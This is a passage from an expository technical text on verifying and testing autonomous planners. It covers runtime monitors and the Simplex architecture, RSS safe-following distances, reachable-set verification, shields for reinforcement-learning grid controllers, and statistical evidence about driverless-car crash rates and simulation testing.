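The simple checks above rely on the state changing in separate steps. When quantities can grow without limit, planning becomes undecidable, meaning that no program can always determine whether a plan exists. Wang and Abdulaziz avoid this by accepting only whole-number quantities whose limits their program can calculate. Voltages and vehicle positions change continuously, so a validator has to solve equations between actions. Reachable-set calculations, and proofs like those about ACAS X, cover all possible motions together but need a simplified model of the physics.

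Uncertain outcomes multiply the cases that a proof of safety must cover. A plan with 20 actions that can each succeed or fail has about a million possible histories. A claim about expected cost is easier to check if the planner supplies a table of the expected cost from each state, because the checker can test each entry against the entries for the states that may follow. The probabilities are still assumptions. If the robot in Nau's example gets a flat tyre once in 100 trips instead of once in 1,000, the proof is still valid, but the robot will be stranded ten times as often as the model predicts.

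Other people can choose what they do, so the proof has to assume a limit on their behaviour. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, and the one behind reacts after half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the car in front never brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared, a gap of about 18 metres is enough to avoid a collision. If the car in front hits a stationary lorry and stops at once, the car behind needs about 43 metres. If a planner always left that much room, other drivers would keep moving into the gap.

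## Checking a plan while it is being carried out

A car can repeat a gap calculation like that one many times a second and refuse any plan that would bring it too close. This check is done by a runtime monitor, a fairly simple program that checks the output of a more complicated planner. The monitor either accepts the plan or substitutes a safe fallback, such as braking to a stop. Engineers then have to verify only the monitor and the fallback, so they can use a planner that nobody knows how to verify, such as a neural network.

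The classic design, the Simplex architecture, runs two controllers in parallel, a high-performance one that may be hard to verify and a conservative one that is very carefully built (*Certified Control*, 2021). F-16 fighters have a similar system that supervises the pilot. When it predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026).

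### Why a fallback must always be ready

A monitor has to reject any plan that would make the fallback unusable by the next check, as well as plans that lead straight to a collision. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary lorry at 20 metres per second. Its fallback is to brake at 4 metres per second squared, which takes 50 metres, and the monitor checks the plan ten times a second. When the lorry is 51 metres away, the car can still stop. But if the car holds its speed until the next check, the lorry will be 49 metres away and the fallback will no longer work. The monitor therefore has to brake at 51 metres, about two and a half seconds before the car would hit the lorry.

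The monitor may accept a plan only if a safe fallback will still exist at the next check. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as recoverable if the fallback controller can keep the system safe indefinitely from that state. If the car starts in a recoverable state and the monitor accepts only plans that lead to another recoverable state, the car always has a safe fallback. When a check fails or takes too long, the car carries out the fallback that passed the previous check.

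The hard part is working out which states are recoverable. Engineers can calculate them in advance, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that approximations cheap enough to check quickly tend to leave out many recoverable states, so the monitor intervenes unnecessarily. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) instead have the monitor check the fallback controller during operation, so nobody has to prove beforehand that the controller is safe. In their simulations of groups of F-16s, the neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the aircraft did not collide.

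### A safe following distance

Mobileye's safe-distance rules come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed at the company. They began with five common-sense rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, be careful where you can't see far, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. They then turned the rules into conditions that a program can check. For the first rule, the car behind must keep a distance of at least

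d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/2b − v₂²/2B,

or zero if the result is negative. Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind and v₂ that of the car in front. The car behind takes a time ρ to respond, and may accelerate by up to a in that time. It then brakes by at least b, while the car in front brakes by at most B.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the response time is 1 second, a is 3 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². While it responds, the car behind covers 21.5 metres and speeds up to 23 m/s. It then needs 23²/8 = 66.1 metres to stop. The car in front stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The safe distance is 21.5 + 66.1 − 25, or about 63 metres. It changes a good deal with the assumptions:

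| Assumption changed | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 62.6 m |
| The car's own braking is at least 6 m/s² | 40.6 m |
| The response time is 0.5 seconds | 43.2 m |
| The car in front may brake at 10 m/s² | 67.6 m |
| The car in front may stop instantly | 87.6 m |

If the gap becomes too small, the car behind must brake at a rate of at least b once its response time is over, and keep braking until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, provided the car in front never brakes harder than B and never reverses. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to confirm the result for cars following each other in a lane.

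The proof guarantees safety only if its assumptions hold. If a car keeps the 62.6-metre gap but the car in front brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, then in the worst case the car behind needs 5 more metres to stop and hits the car in front at about 23 km/h. If the car in front brakes at 8 m/s² but worn tyres cut the following car's braking to 3 m/s², the collision happens at 41 km/h.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that always assuming the worst would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the values, because these determine what drivers may assume about one another. This is sensible because a company that sets its own values can shorten the gap between cars by assuming better brakes.

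A standard exists for the assumptions, but not yet for their numerical values. IEEE, an international engineering association, published standard 2846 in April 2022. It defines a minimum set of assumptions and scenarios that developers must consider in their safety models (IEEE, 2022). A guide to applying it, IEEE 3321, followed in April 2025. An amendment, 2846a, adds more scenarios and types of road user. IEEE (2026) reported in May that the approved draft was on sale and that the formal version would follow in the summer. IEEE warns that compliance "does not guarantee the safety of the overall system".

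### Everything other drivers could lawfully do

RSS has a separate formula for each kind of encounter. A research group at the Technical University of Munich instead calculates every place that other road users could reach, known as their reachable set. For example, a car travelling at 10 m/s that can accelerate at 3 m/s² and brake at 8 m/s² will be between 6 and 11.5 metres further on after one second. After three seconds it could be anywhere from 6 to 43.5 metres further on, unless a speed limit keeps it below that. A plan that had to avoid such sets for eight seconds would hardly ever exist in a city, so the monitor verifies a short piece of the plan and a way to stop after it:

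1. The planner proposes a trajectory.
2. The monitor calculates where each road user could be at each moment without breaking traffic rules.
3. It checks that the first part of the trajectory stays clear of all these places.
4. It looks for a manoeuvre that starts at the end of that part, also stays clear, and ends in a safe stop.
5. If both checks succeed, the car drives the first part and stores the manoeuvre. Otherwise it uses the manoeuvre it stored in the previous cycle.

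Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, call the resulting guarantee legal safety, meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as everyone else obeys the traffic rules. They tested the monitor in critical urban situations recorded in real traffic. According to the abstract printed by Inverse, the car drove only safe trajectories even when the monitor was paired with a planner that was unaware of any other traffic, so all the safety had to come from the monitor. Matthias Althoff, one of the researchers, says in a statement from TUM (2020) that simulations showed no loss of driving performance. Recorded drivers can't react to the simulated car, though, so such tests are better evidence about collisions than about how well the car fits into traffic. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification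 of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, had tested an earlier version on a real automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University.

Computing time limits how detailed a monitor's models can be. *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022) reports that a general-purpose method took 64 seconds to prove that one trajectory, lasting about three seconds, was safe among six other vehicles, allowing for disturbances and measurement errors. An on-board monitor has to finish each check in a fraction of a second, so it has to use simpler models, for example by treating other vehicles as boxes with limits on speed and acceleration. A late result isn't dangerous, because the car still has its stored manoeuvre, but frequent late results would make the car brake constantly.

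*SanDRA* (2025) applies the method to check driving decisions proposed by a large language model. It uses other vehicles' most likely paths to rule out manoeuvres that would break traffic rules, and their full reachable sets to rule out collisions.

### What can still go wrong on the road

A monitor can't keep a car away from a cyclist that no sensor has detected, and if it uses the same list of objects as the planner, it will also miss any cyclist who isn't on that list. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore extends the monitor to perception, using algorithms or sensors that work in different ways. For example, a simple program could use lidar to detect that something solid is ahead without identifying it. That might have helped in Uber's 2018 crash, where the software lost track of Elaine Herzberg's movement each time it reclassified her.

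Hidden areas are easier to deal with, because the car can calculate which areas it can't see. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) applies reachable sets to these areas. The monitor can assume that a vehicle is just out of sight and require the car to be able to stop for it. If the car can see only 15 metres of clear road, responds in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s², its maximum speed is about 33 km/h.

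Legal safety also doesn't cover crashes caused by drivers who run red lights. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that no car can be safe from everything others might do. A car with traffic on all sides can't escape if a neighbour swerves into it, and avoiding such situations would mean "staying in the parking lot". They aim for a car that never causes an accident and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. This is a fair way to assign blame, but it does little for a passenger hurt by a driver who ran a red light. Developers can protect passengers better in some cases by having the monitor drop an assumption once a driver visibly breaks it, such as the assumption that a speeding car will respect the limit. They can also have the planner drive more defensively than the monitor requires.

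The gentler the planned stop, the further ahead the monitor has to check and the more often it finds a possible conflict. From 20 m/s, a stop at 2 m/s² takes 10 seconds and 100 metres, while one at 8 m/s² takes 2.5 seconds and 25 metres. *Tackling Occlusions* uses 4 m/s² as a compromise. It also argues that the car will rarely have to perform the stop, because the planner usually finds another acceptable trajectory first. This is a good argument for planning a fairly harsh stop, provided the monitor also considers the vehicles behind.

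The fallback can injure someone. Cruise's car was carrying out a programmed pull-over when it dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and a car that stops in a freeway lane may be hit from behind. Under RSS, the driver behind would usually be at fault. Reachable-set monitors can check the fallback against the possible movements of every detected vehicle, including those behind, and reject a stop in a dangerous place. But that check would not have helped the pedestrian under the Cruise car, because the software had lost track of where she was.

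### Shields for learned controllers

In reinforcement learning, researchers call a runtime monitor a shield. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a shield can remove unsafe actions from the policy's choices, reject an unsafe proposal, or change it into a safe one. Suppose a policy proposes discharging a battery at 8 MW into a line that can carry only 5 MW. A shield that rejects the action might leave the battery idle. One that uses projection would choose the nearest safe action, 5 MW. The grid-control software described in *CommonPower* (2024) has a built-in option for projection.

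Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a shield in the grid simulator Grid2Op. The shield simulates each proposed action one step ahead. If any line would exceed 98% of its rating, the controller does nothing instead. In 20 runs on a small grid, each with a forced line outage, the average results were:

| Controller | Steps survived, out of 200 | Peak line loading | Actions vetoed |
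|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Learned policy with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield more than tripled the policy's survival time, but it did not keep the lines within their ratings. Doing nothing is a safe fallback only if the grid is already safe, and after an outage a line may be overloaded whatever the policy proposes. The two-level policy needed a veto only once in four runs, so most of its advantage probably came from better decisions. The evidence is also weak. The paper is a single-author draft that still contains an instruction to insert the charts, and its policies could only disconnect a line or do nothing. On a larger grid, the policy survived all 200 steps even without the shield.

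Shields can also keep voltage within limits while a controller learns. In *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026), correcting actions predicted to break the limits brought the violation rate close to zero. The paper notes that this doesn't establish that the learned policy would be safe on its own. When several devices act at once, a shield must check their actions together, because two changes that are harmless separately can jointly break a voltage limit. *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (2026) does this with a classifier that switches to a backup policy when the combination looks unsafe.

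Earlier aircraft research produced a design called a Safety Net, which corrects a neural network's errors in advance. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, compared different networks for this design and released the first open-source version. They trained the networks to reproduce the tables of two simplified collision-avoidance systems based on early ACAS X prototypes. Because the tables contain the right answer for every point, the researchers could test the networks on every point and store each mistake, with its correction, in a second table. In flight, a check module looks in the second table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

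The networks for turns were right at 99.65% of about 2.15 million points, leaving roughly 7,500 to correct. Those for climbs and descents were right at 97.77%. The system for turns needs about 5 MB of memory and the one for climbs and descents about 234 MB, compared with at least 4 GB for a table-based ACAS X. On a workstation processor, the two systems took 20 and 46 microseconds per advisory, respectively, and the aircraft needs only about one advisory a second.

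The guarantee covers only the points in the tables. The system rounds a real encounter to the nearest point, and the advisory there may not suit the aircraft's exact position. The version for turns also assumes both aircraft fly at a constant 200 feet per second. The real ACAS X would need far more memory. If an entry in the original table is wrong, matching the table perfectly reproduces the error.

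### Aircraft and grids that cannot stop

An aircraft can't pull over, but a fallback doesn't have to end in a standstill. It only has to bring the system to a condition in which it can safely remain, at least until someone takes over. In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested a monitor called Guardrails on a modified F-16, with a level 180-degree turn as its fallback. The monitor blends this turn with the pilot's commands:

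command = (1 − λ)·pilot + λ·fallback, with λ = e^(−βh),

where h is the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have if it began the turn now, and β sets how suddenly the monitor takes over. With β = 1, the fallback has a weight of 5% at h = 3, 61% at h = 0.5 and 100% at h = 0.

Over five flights and 14 tests, a pilot tried to break the limits. The aircraft did not cross a virtual boundary and stayed between its altitude limits. It briefly exceeded a 4 g limit on acceleration by a fraction of a g, because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. It also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, and the monitor intervened earlier than necessary near the lower altitude limit. The model treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind. Singletary runs a company that develops such monitors, but the results are measurements from a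 real aircraft, which most work on shields lacks. The tests didn't include a learned controller, whose commands might test the monitor in ways that the pilot's did not.

A power grid may have no safe fallback. Real-time contingency analysis can show an operator that losing one more line would cause an overload, but it can't guarantee that a remedy exists. Hassouna and colleagues faced this problem in a version of their learned grid controller that applies N-1 security. The controller takes the ten actions its network ranks highest, simulates each one with the loss of each line, and chooses the action with the lowest worst-case loading. If all ten would lead to an overload after some failure, it ignores possible failures and chooses the action that is best for the grid's current state. The researchers also excluded one line from the test because earlier work had found that losing it always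 starts a cascade within three steps.

Supporters of shields can fairly argue that a filter without a guarantee is better than none, as Malik's survival times suggest. As a last resort, grid operators can also cut off some customers to keep the power on for the rest. But that works only if the problem is a shortage of power or an overloaded line. In Spain in April 2025 the problem was high voltage, and cutting off customers may have made it worse.

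## Testing planners and counting their failures

A runtime monitor stops only the plans that are dangerous according to its own sensor data and assumptions. To find out how many dangerous plans get through, engineers have to run the whole system and count its failures, which takes an enormous amount of testing when failures are rare.

### How many miles a test needs

Suppose a car has a probability p of failing in any given mile. The probability that it drives n miles without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn). If that probability is only 5%, a clean test of n miles lets engineers be 95% confident that the true rate is below p. Setting e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives

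n = −ln(0.05)/p ≈ 3/p.

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) applied this to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. The rate has since risen and fallen back to almost the same level. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts it at 1.10, which gives 272 million miles.

Those miles have to be free of deaths. One death raises the requirement to about 431 million miles, and two raise it to 572 million. Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026, almost exactly the minimum. But the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) counts two deaths in the crashes that all automated-driving companies have reported since 2021. If both involved driverless Waymo cars, the company has driven less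 than half the miles it needs. The national death rate is also a rough comparison for a service that drives mostly on city streets.

Estimating the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would have to be involved in about 96 deaths for the estimate to be within 20% of the true value. At the death rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 42 years at the 4 million miles a week that Waymo now reports.

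Testing for more common events takes much less driving. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a developer could show that its cars match that rate with under 4 million miles free of reported injuries. California requires 50,000 miles in each test phase. Driving that far without a failure would only rule out failure rates above one every 17,000 miles, whereas people have a reported crash about once every 500,000 miles.

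### What an update does to the evidence

The calculation assumes that the car doesn't change during the test. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) puts Waymo's mileage at the time at about 2 million a week, so one release would have needed 136 weeks to cover 272 million miles. After 11 weeks, Waymo began to replace the release that had the school-bus defect. Even if the whole fleet had used that release throughout, it would have driven only about 22 million miles. If there had been no deaths in that distance, the test would show only that the release's death rate was below 13.6 per 100 million miles, which is 12 times the national average.

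At today's mileage, the wait would be about 16 months, which is still too long to leave known faults uncorrected. Developers therefore have to argue that evidence from old versions applies to the new one.

One argument for keeping the old evidence is that most of the software stays the same. Engineers can run the old and new versions on the same recorded situations and compare the plans. Where the plans match, the old evidence still counts, and the engineers can concentrate on the differences. This works only if the recordings include the situations that matter. For the August 2025 release, those were situations where the car seemed to be blocking a school bus.

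A developer can also cite its safety record. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers after about 170 million miles, and the same figure after 271 million miles and many further updates. This is decent evidence that the company's updates don't usually make its cars much less safe. But a single bad release can barely change a cumulative average. If a release had driven 22 million of the 271 million miles and doubled the injury rate, the overall reduction would have fallen from 82% to 81%.

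Bev Littlewood and colleagues put the argument in statistical terms in a 2020 paper on replacing software with a version thought to be better. The assessor has to state how confident she is that the new version is no worse. If she is 95% sure that the old version met the target and 90% sure that the new one is at least as safe, she can be at least 85% sure that the new one meets the target. The 90% figure is hard to justify, and driving the old version for more miles won't raise it.

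### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

Waymo publishes the largest comparison, covering its 271.3 million driverless miles in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The comparison includes crashes that other drivers caused.

| Outcome, per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
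| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The human figures come from police records and traffic counts in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo's researchers weight them towards the areas where its cars drive most, since a mile in central San Francisco is riskier than one in a quiet suburb. They also raise the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

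The serious-injury figure is based on about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance could plausibly have produced anything from 1 to 9 crashes, so the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%. The range for injuries of any kind is narrower, about 79% to 85%, because it is based on more than 180 crashes. Neither range includes uncertainty in the human benchmark.

The gains vary a lot by type of crash.

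| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Front-to-rear crashes fell least, largely because a car can do only so much about the driver behind it.

Waymo researchers wrote the peer-reviewed version of this work, which covers 56.7 million miles. It found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer with pedestrians, according to Waymo. The best outside check is by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* used descriptions of 736 crashes of automated cars and classed only 22% as serious enough for a person to have reported to the police. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million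 miles between 2021 and 2024. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. Allowing for chance in a count of 64 crashes, the reduction could be roughly 60% to 76%. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports an 81% reduction in injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure.

Results for single cities are less reliable. Collision Repair Mag lists reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but a rate 4% higher than human drivers' in Austin. The Austin figure is almost no evidence either way, because it covers only 555,000 miles, in which human drivers would have had perhaps two crashes.

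Insurance claims data don't depend on what people tell the police. A study of 25.3 million Waymo miles found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were 86% and 90% when Waymo was compared with recent cars that have modern driver assistance, so the difference isn't explained by the age of the other cars. However, the insurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo.

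Empty cars are a more serious problem for the injury figures. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, finds that the car was empty in 52% of driverless crashes. An empty car has no passengers to hurt, so an equally violent crash can cause fewer injuries. Among the crashes Jang compares for severity, somebody was hurt in 28% of those with driverless cars and 66% of those with human drivers. When the driverless car had a passenger, the share rose to 44%. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the gap in severity. The fall in airbag deployments suggests there are also fewer violent crashes, since airbag deployment depends much less on whether anyone is in the back seat.

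Jang's main method doesn't need mileage data, so it can include companies that publish none. It compares the mix of crash types and finds that turns across another vehicle's path and single-vehicle crashes make up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. In rear-end crashes above a certain severity, automated cars hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times they were hit. The method can't show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than people do, and it relies on crash reports that the companies write for the federal government. A language model classified 26 crashes in which the damage data showed the automated car striking another vehicle, but its classifications matched the data in only 7 because they reflected how the companies had described the crashes.

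All the comparisons of crash rates depend on Waymo's own mileage figures. Their benchmark is the average for all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, and they don't adjust for the time of day. Quartz (2026) mentions a further objection, that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. None of this could plausibly turn an 80% reduction into an increase on the streets studied. But the benchmark leaves out freeways, where several of the recalled faults occurred, and the results don't carry over to other companies. Even if Tesla's nearly 2 million unsupervised miles had included no injury crashes, that would show only that its rate was below 1.5 per million miles, a limit more than twice Waymo's rate.

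### How a safe fleet can keep breaking the same rule

Waymo's cars can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still keep passing stopped school buses. A fault that injured one extra child per 100 million miles would raise Waymo's injury rate from 0.67 to 0.68 per million miles, a change too small to notice in the crash statistics. Most violations also harm no one, because there is usually no child in the car's path. Crash data therefore reveal such a fault late, if ever.

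Counts of violations have the opposite weakness, because they are hard to interpret without the number of opportunities to commit one. CBS News reported that Waymo had received 20 citations in Austin between the start of the school year and 1 December 2025. Education Week (2026) quoted Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that the cars safely passed through thousands of school-bus encounters a week across the country and did better than human drivers. He may be right, since US drivers break school-bus laws an estimated 42 million times a year. Checking his claim would require violations per encounter for Waymo's cars and for human drivers in the same places.

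Still, one reason to treat the car's violations differently from human drivers' is that every car with the same software release can start making the same mistake on the same day, while human drivers make theirs separately. An average over past releases gives little information about a new fault of this kind, so regulators need to track violations of particular rules as well as crashes.

California's new rules move some way towards this. Companies no longer have to report disengagements, the moments when the automated system hands over control or a test driver takes it. They must instead report total mileage, system failures that make a test driver take over, cars that get stuck in a live lane, and hard braking by test cars. Hard braking happens often enough to measure within weeks, although a car can lower its count by braking too late.

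### Testing in simulation

In a simulator, engineers can repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times without hurting anyone. The simplest method replays recorded traffic with the new planner controlling one of the cars. In a 2021 study, Waymo's John Scanlon and colleagues reconstructed 72 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated Waymo's car in the place of each driver. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused the crash. When it replaced the other driver, the only crashes it could do nothing about were those in which it was hit from behind.

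Cars replayed from a recording can't respond to the planner being tested, so simulators with reactive traffic either give the other cars simple rules for keeping their distance or train them to imitate human drivers. Daniel Dauner and colleagues showed in 2023 that the planners that best predicted a human driver's recorded path could drive poorly in a simulation that responded to them, while a simple rule-based planner drove well.

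Most simulated miles are uneventful, so adversarial search steers the simulation towards failure. In adaptive stress testing, which Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues applied to ACAS X in 2015, a program chooses the disturbances, such as small changes in an intruder's course. It scores higher for bringing the aircraft closer together and for choosing disturbances that are likely in real life. This produces a list of plausible ways to fail, but not a failure rate, because the search is biased towards failures.

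Importance sampling lets engineers simulate rare, dangerous events more often and still estimate the real crash rate. Suppose another driver cuts in very closely in 1 of every 10,000 lane changes, and the planner crashes in 1 of every 100 of those cases. The real crash rate is one in a million lane changes, so a plain simulation needs about 100 million runs to produce 100 crashes. If an engineer makes the other driver cut in closely in half of the simulated lane changes, the planner crashes in 1 of every 200 runs, and 100 crashes take about 20,000 runs.

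She corrects for the bias by weighting each crash by how much more often the simulation produced its situation. Close cut-ins are 5,000 times as common in the simulation (1/2 against 1/10,000), so each crash counts as 1/5,000. The estimate is

(100/20,000) × (1/5,000) = 1/1,000,000,

the right answer for a 5,000th of the work. Ding Zhao and colleagues, who used this method in 2016 on lane changes recorded in Michigan, reported gains of 2,000 to 20,000 times.

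The gain depends on knowing which situations are dangerous. If the planner also had a rare fault in ordinary lane changes, the 20,000 runs would probably include no crash caused by it, and the engineer would never learn of the fault. If one such crash did occur, it would count as about 2 instead of 1/5,000 and raise the estimate a hundredfold. The estimate also relies on road data for the frequency of close cut-ins. If they are twice as common as in the data, the true crash rate is double the estimate, and adding runs would not correct the error.

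### How well simulation predicts the road

Few studies have directly tested whether simulated results hold in the real world. In 2020, Daniel Fremont and colleagues used a simulator to choose pedestrian encounters, then staged them on a test track with a real automated car and a dummy. About 60% of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and more than 90% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track. Simulation can therefore help decide what to test on a track. But the study covered only one car and a small number of runs, and even a few "safe" cases that turn out unsafe would matter in a fleet that meets thousands of pedestrians a day.

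Waymo's road data provide a looser check on simulation. The Chandler simulations suggested that the car would avoid most crashes except those in which it was hit from behind. Five years later, front-to-rear crashes show the smallest significant reduction of any type in the road data, so the simulations got the overall pattern right. But they started from crashes that people had caused, and records of those crashes contain few of the mistakes that only a planner makes, such as driving past a school bus because it has inferred that it is holding the bus up.

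### Separating a bad policy from a hopeless situation

When a planner fails in a generated test, engineers need to know whether any planner could have succeeded, or they may spend weeks on failures that nobody could have prevented. In 2022, Marcel Steinmetz, Jörg Hoffmann and colleagues developed an automatic method for testing learned policies that counts a failure as a bug only if a different policy would have done better from the same state.

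Suppose a learned policy has to reconnect two groups of customers, one with a demand of 3 MW and one of 2 MW. Feeder A has 3 MW to spare and feeder B has 2 MW. The policy connects the 2 MW group to A, and the larger group no longer fits anywhere. A test would go like this:

1. A program produces test states by taking random actions from a known state, favouring states where the policy does badly or that differ from earlier ones.
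2. It runs the policy, which leaves 3 MW of customers without power.
3. It gives the starting state to an ordinary planner, which finds a plan: the larger group on A and the smaller on B. The failure was avoidable, so the policy has a bug.

If feeder B had also been damaged, the planner might have proved that no plan exists, and the failure would not be due to a fault in the policy. If the planner runs out of time before finding a plan or proving that none exists, it remains unknown whether the policy was at fault.

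Engineers can miss a policy's mistake if they check the wrong state. Suppose the switches can't be moved back, so the policy's first action makes the problem unsolvable. If the engineers started the test after that action, they wouldn't blame the policy, because no solution would exist from there. Checking each state along the way shows that the problem was solvable before that action but not after it.

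The same approach finds wasteful plans. If the policy takes 12 actions and the planner finds a plan with 8, the policy has a bug even though it reaches the goal. A lower bound showing that every plan needs at least 12 actions would rule out such a bug. Later work by Jan Eisenhut, Hoffmann and colleagues avoids some of these searches by comparing related states. A policy that succeeds when feeder B has 2 MW to spare should also succeed when the feeder has 4 MW to spare, since the same plan still works. If the policy fails in the second case, that proves it has a bug without running a planner.

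These experiments used standard planning problems with complete models and actions whose outcomes were certain. No planner can determine whether a collision on the road was avoidable. In collision-avoidance tests, Waymo compares its car with a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and already looking at the danger. This is a reasonable substitute for such a planner, but a car that had slowed down earlier might still have avoided a crash that the modelled driver couldn't.

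### Evidence for grids and air traffic

Severe blackouts are too rare for grid operators to estimate their frequency reliably by counting them. To show with 95% confidence that they happen less than once in 20 years, an operator would need 60 years without one, and the grid would change during that time. Operators instead measure problems that occur more often. For example, they record how often a line exceeded its limit, how long the grid was not N-1 secure, and how far reserves fell short.

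Engineers can also replay the past, which is more reliable for a grid than for a car because electricity demand hardly depends on which plants were scheduled. They can run a new unit-commitment program on a year of past days and compare its costs and violations with what happened. The replay relies on a model of the grid, however, which engineers can test against recordings of real disturbances. When much of western North America lost power on 10 August 1996, instruments recorded growing oscillations, but simulations of the event with the standard models produced oscillations that died away. NERC now requires planners to compare their models with the grid's recorded behaviour at least every two years.

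The target for mid-air collisions can be even stricter. When regulators halved the vertical separation between aircraft at high altitudes to 1,000 feet, they set a limit of 2.5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours from errors in holding altitude. Showing directly that this limit is met would take 1.2 billion hours without an accident. Instead, monitoring stations measure how far aircraft stray from their assigned height, which happens on every flight, and a model calculates how often two aircraft's errors would combine to cause a collision. The method's weakness is that the measurements don't cover some errors, such as a pilot climbing to the wrong level after mishearing an instruction.

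Researchers test collision-avoidance systems like ACAS X in a similar way. They build millions of simulated encounters from radar recordings and divide the number of near collisions with the system by the number without it. Monitoring the systems in service then reveals problems that the simulations left out. For example, some crews responded to a TCAS instruction to "adjust vertical speed" by changing it in the wrong direction, so the designers replaced the words with "level off" in the current version of TCAS.

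Flow planners such as SMART should be the easiest to evaluate, because delays and overfull sectors happen every day. The FAA could withhold the tool's recommendations on randomly chosen days and compare the results with those from other days, including how often sectors went over capacity. On the days without recommendations, aircraft would be as safe as they were before the tool existed. After a few months, the agency would have learned much more than it can from counting accepted reroutes.
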